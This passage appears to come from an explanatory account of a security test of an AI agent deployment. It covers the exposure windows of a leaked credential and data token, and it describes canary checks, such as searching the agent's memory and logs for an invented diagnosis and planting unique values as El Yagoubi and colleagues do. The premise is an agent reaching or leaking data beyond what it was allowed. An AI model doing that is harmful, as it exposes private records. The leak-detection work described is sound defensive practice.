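The exposure window was 46 minutes for the credential and 30 for the data token. The report went unread for 20 minutes, and the credential's revocation delay was 16 minutes. The company would therefore shorten the exposure more by watching its mailbox than by finding a provider that revokes credentials instantly.

Cancelling the data token at 10:30 came too late to protect the diagnosis, but the staff should be able to find the tester's 10:02 lookup in the vault's log.

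Finally, the engineer searches the agent's memory, logs and messages for "Varnel's syndrome". If the invented diagnosis turns up anywhere the agent could read it, the company has to find out how it got there. El Yagoubi and colleagues also plant unique values to detect leaks, and they use a language model to look for passages that exact searches miss.
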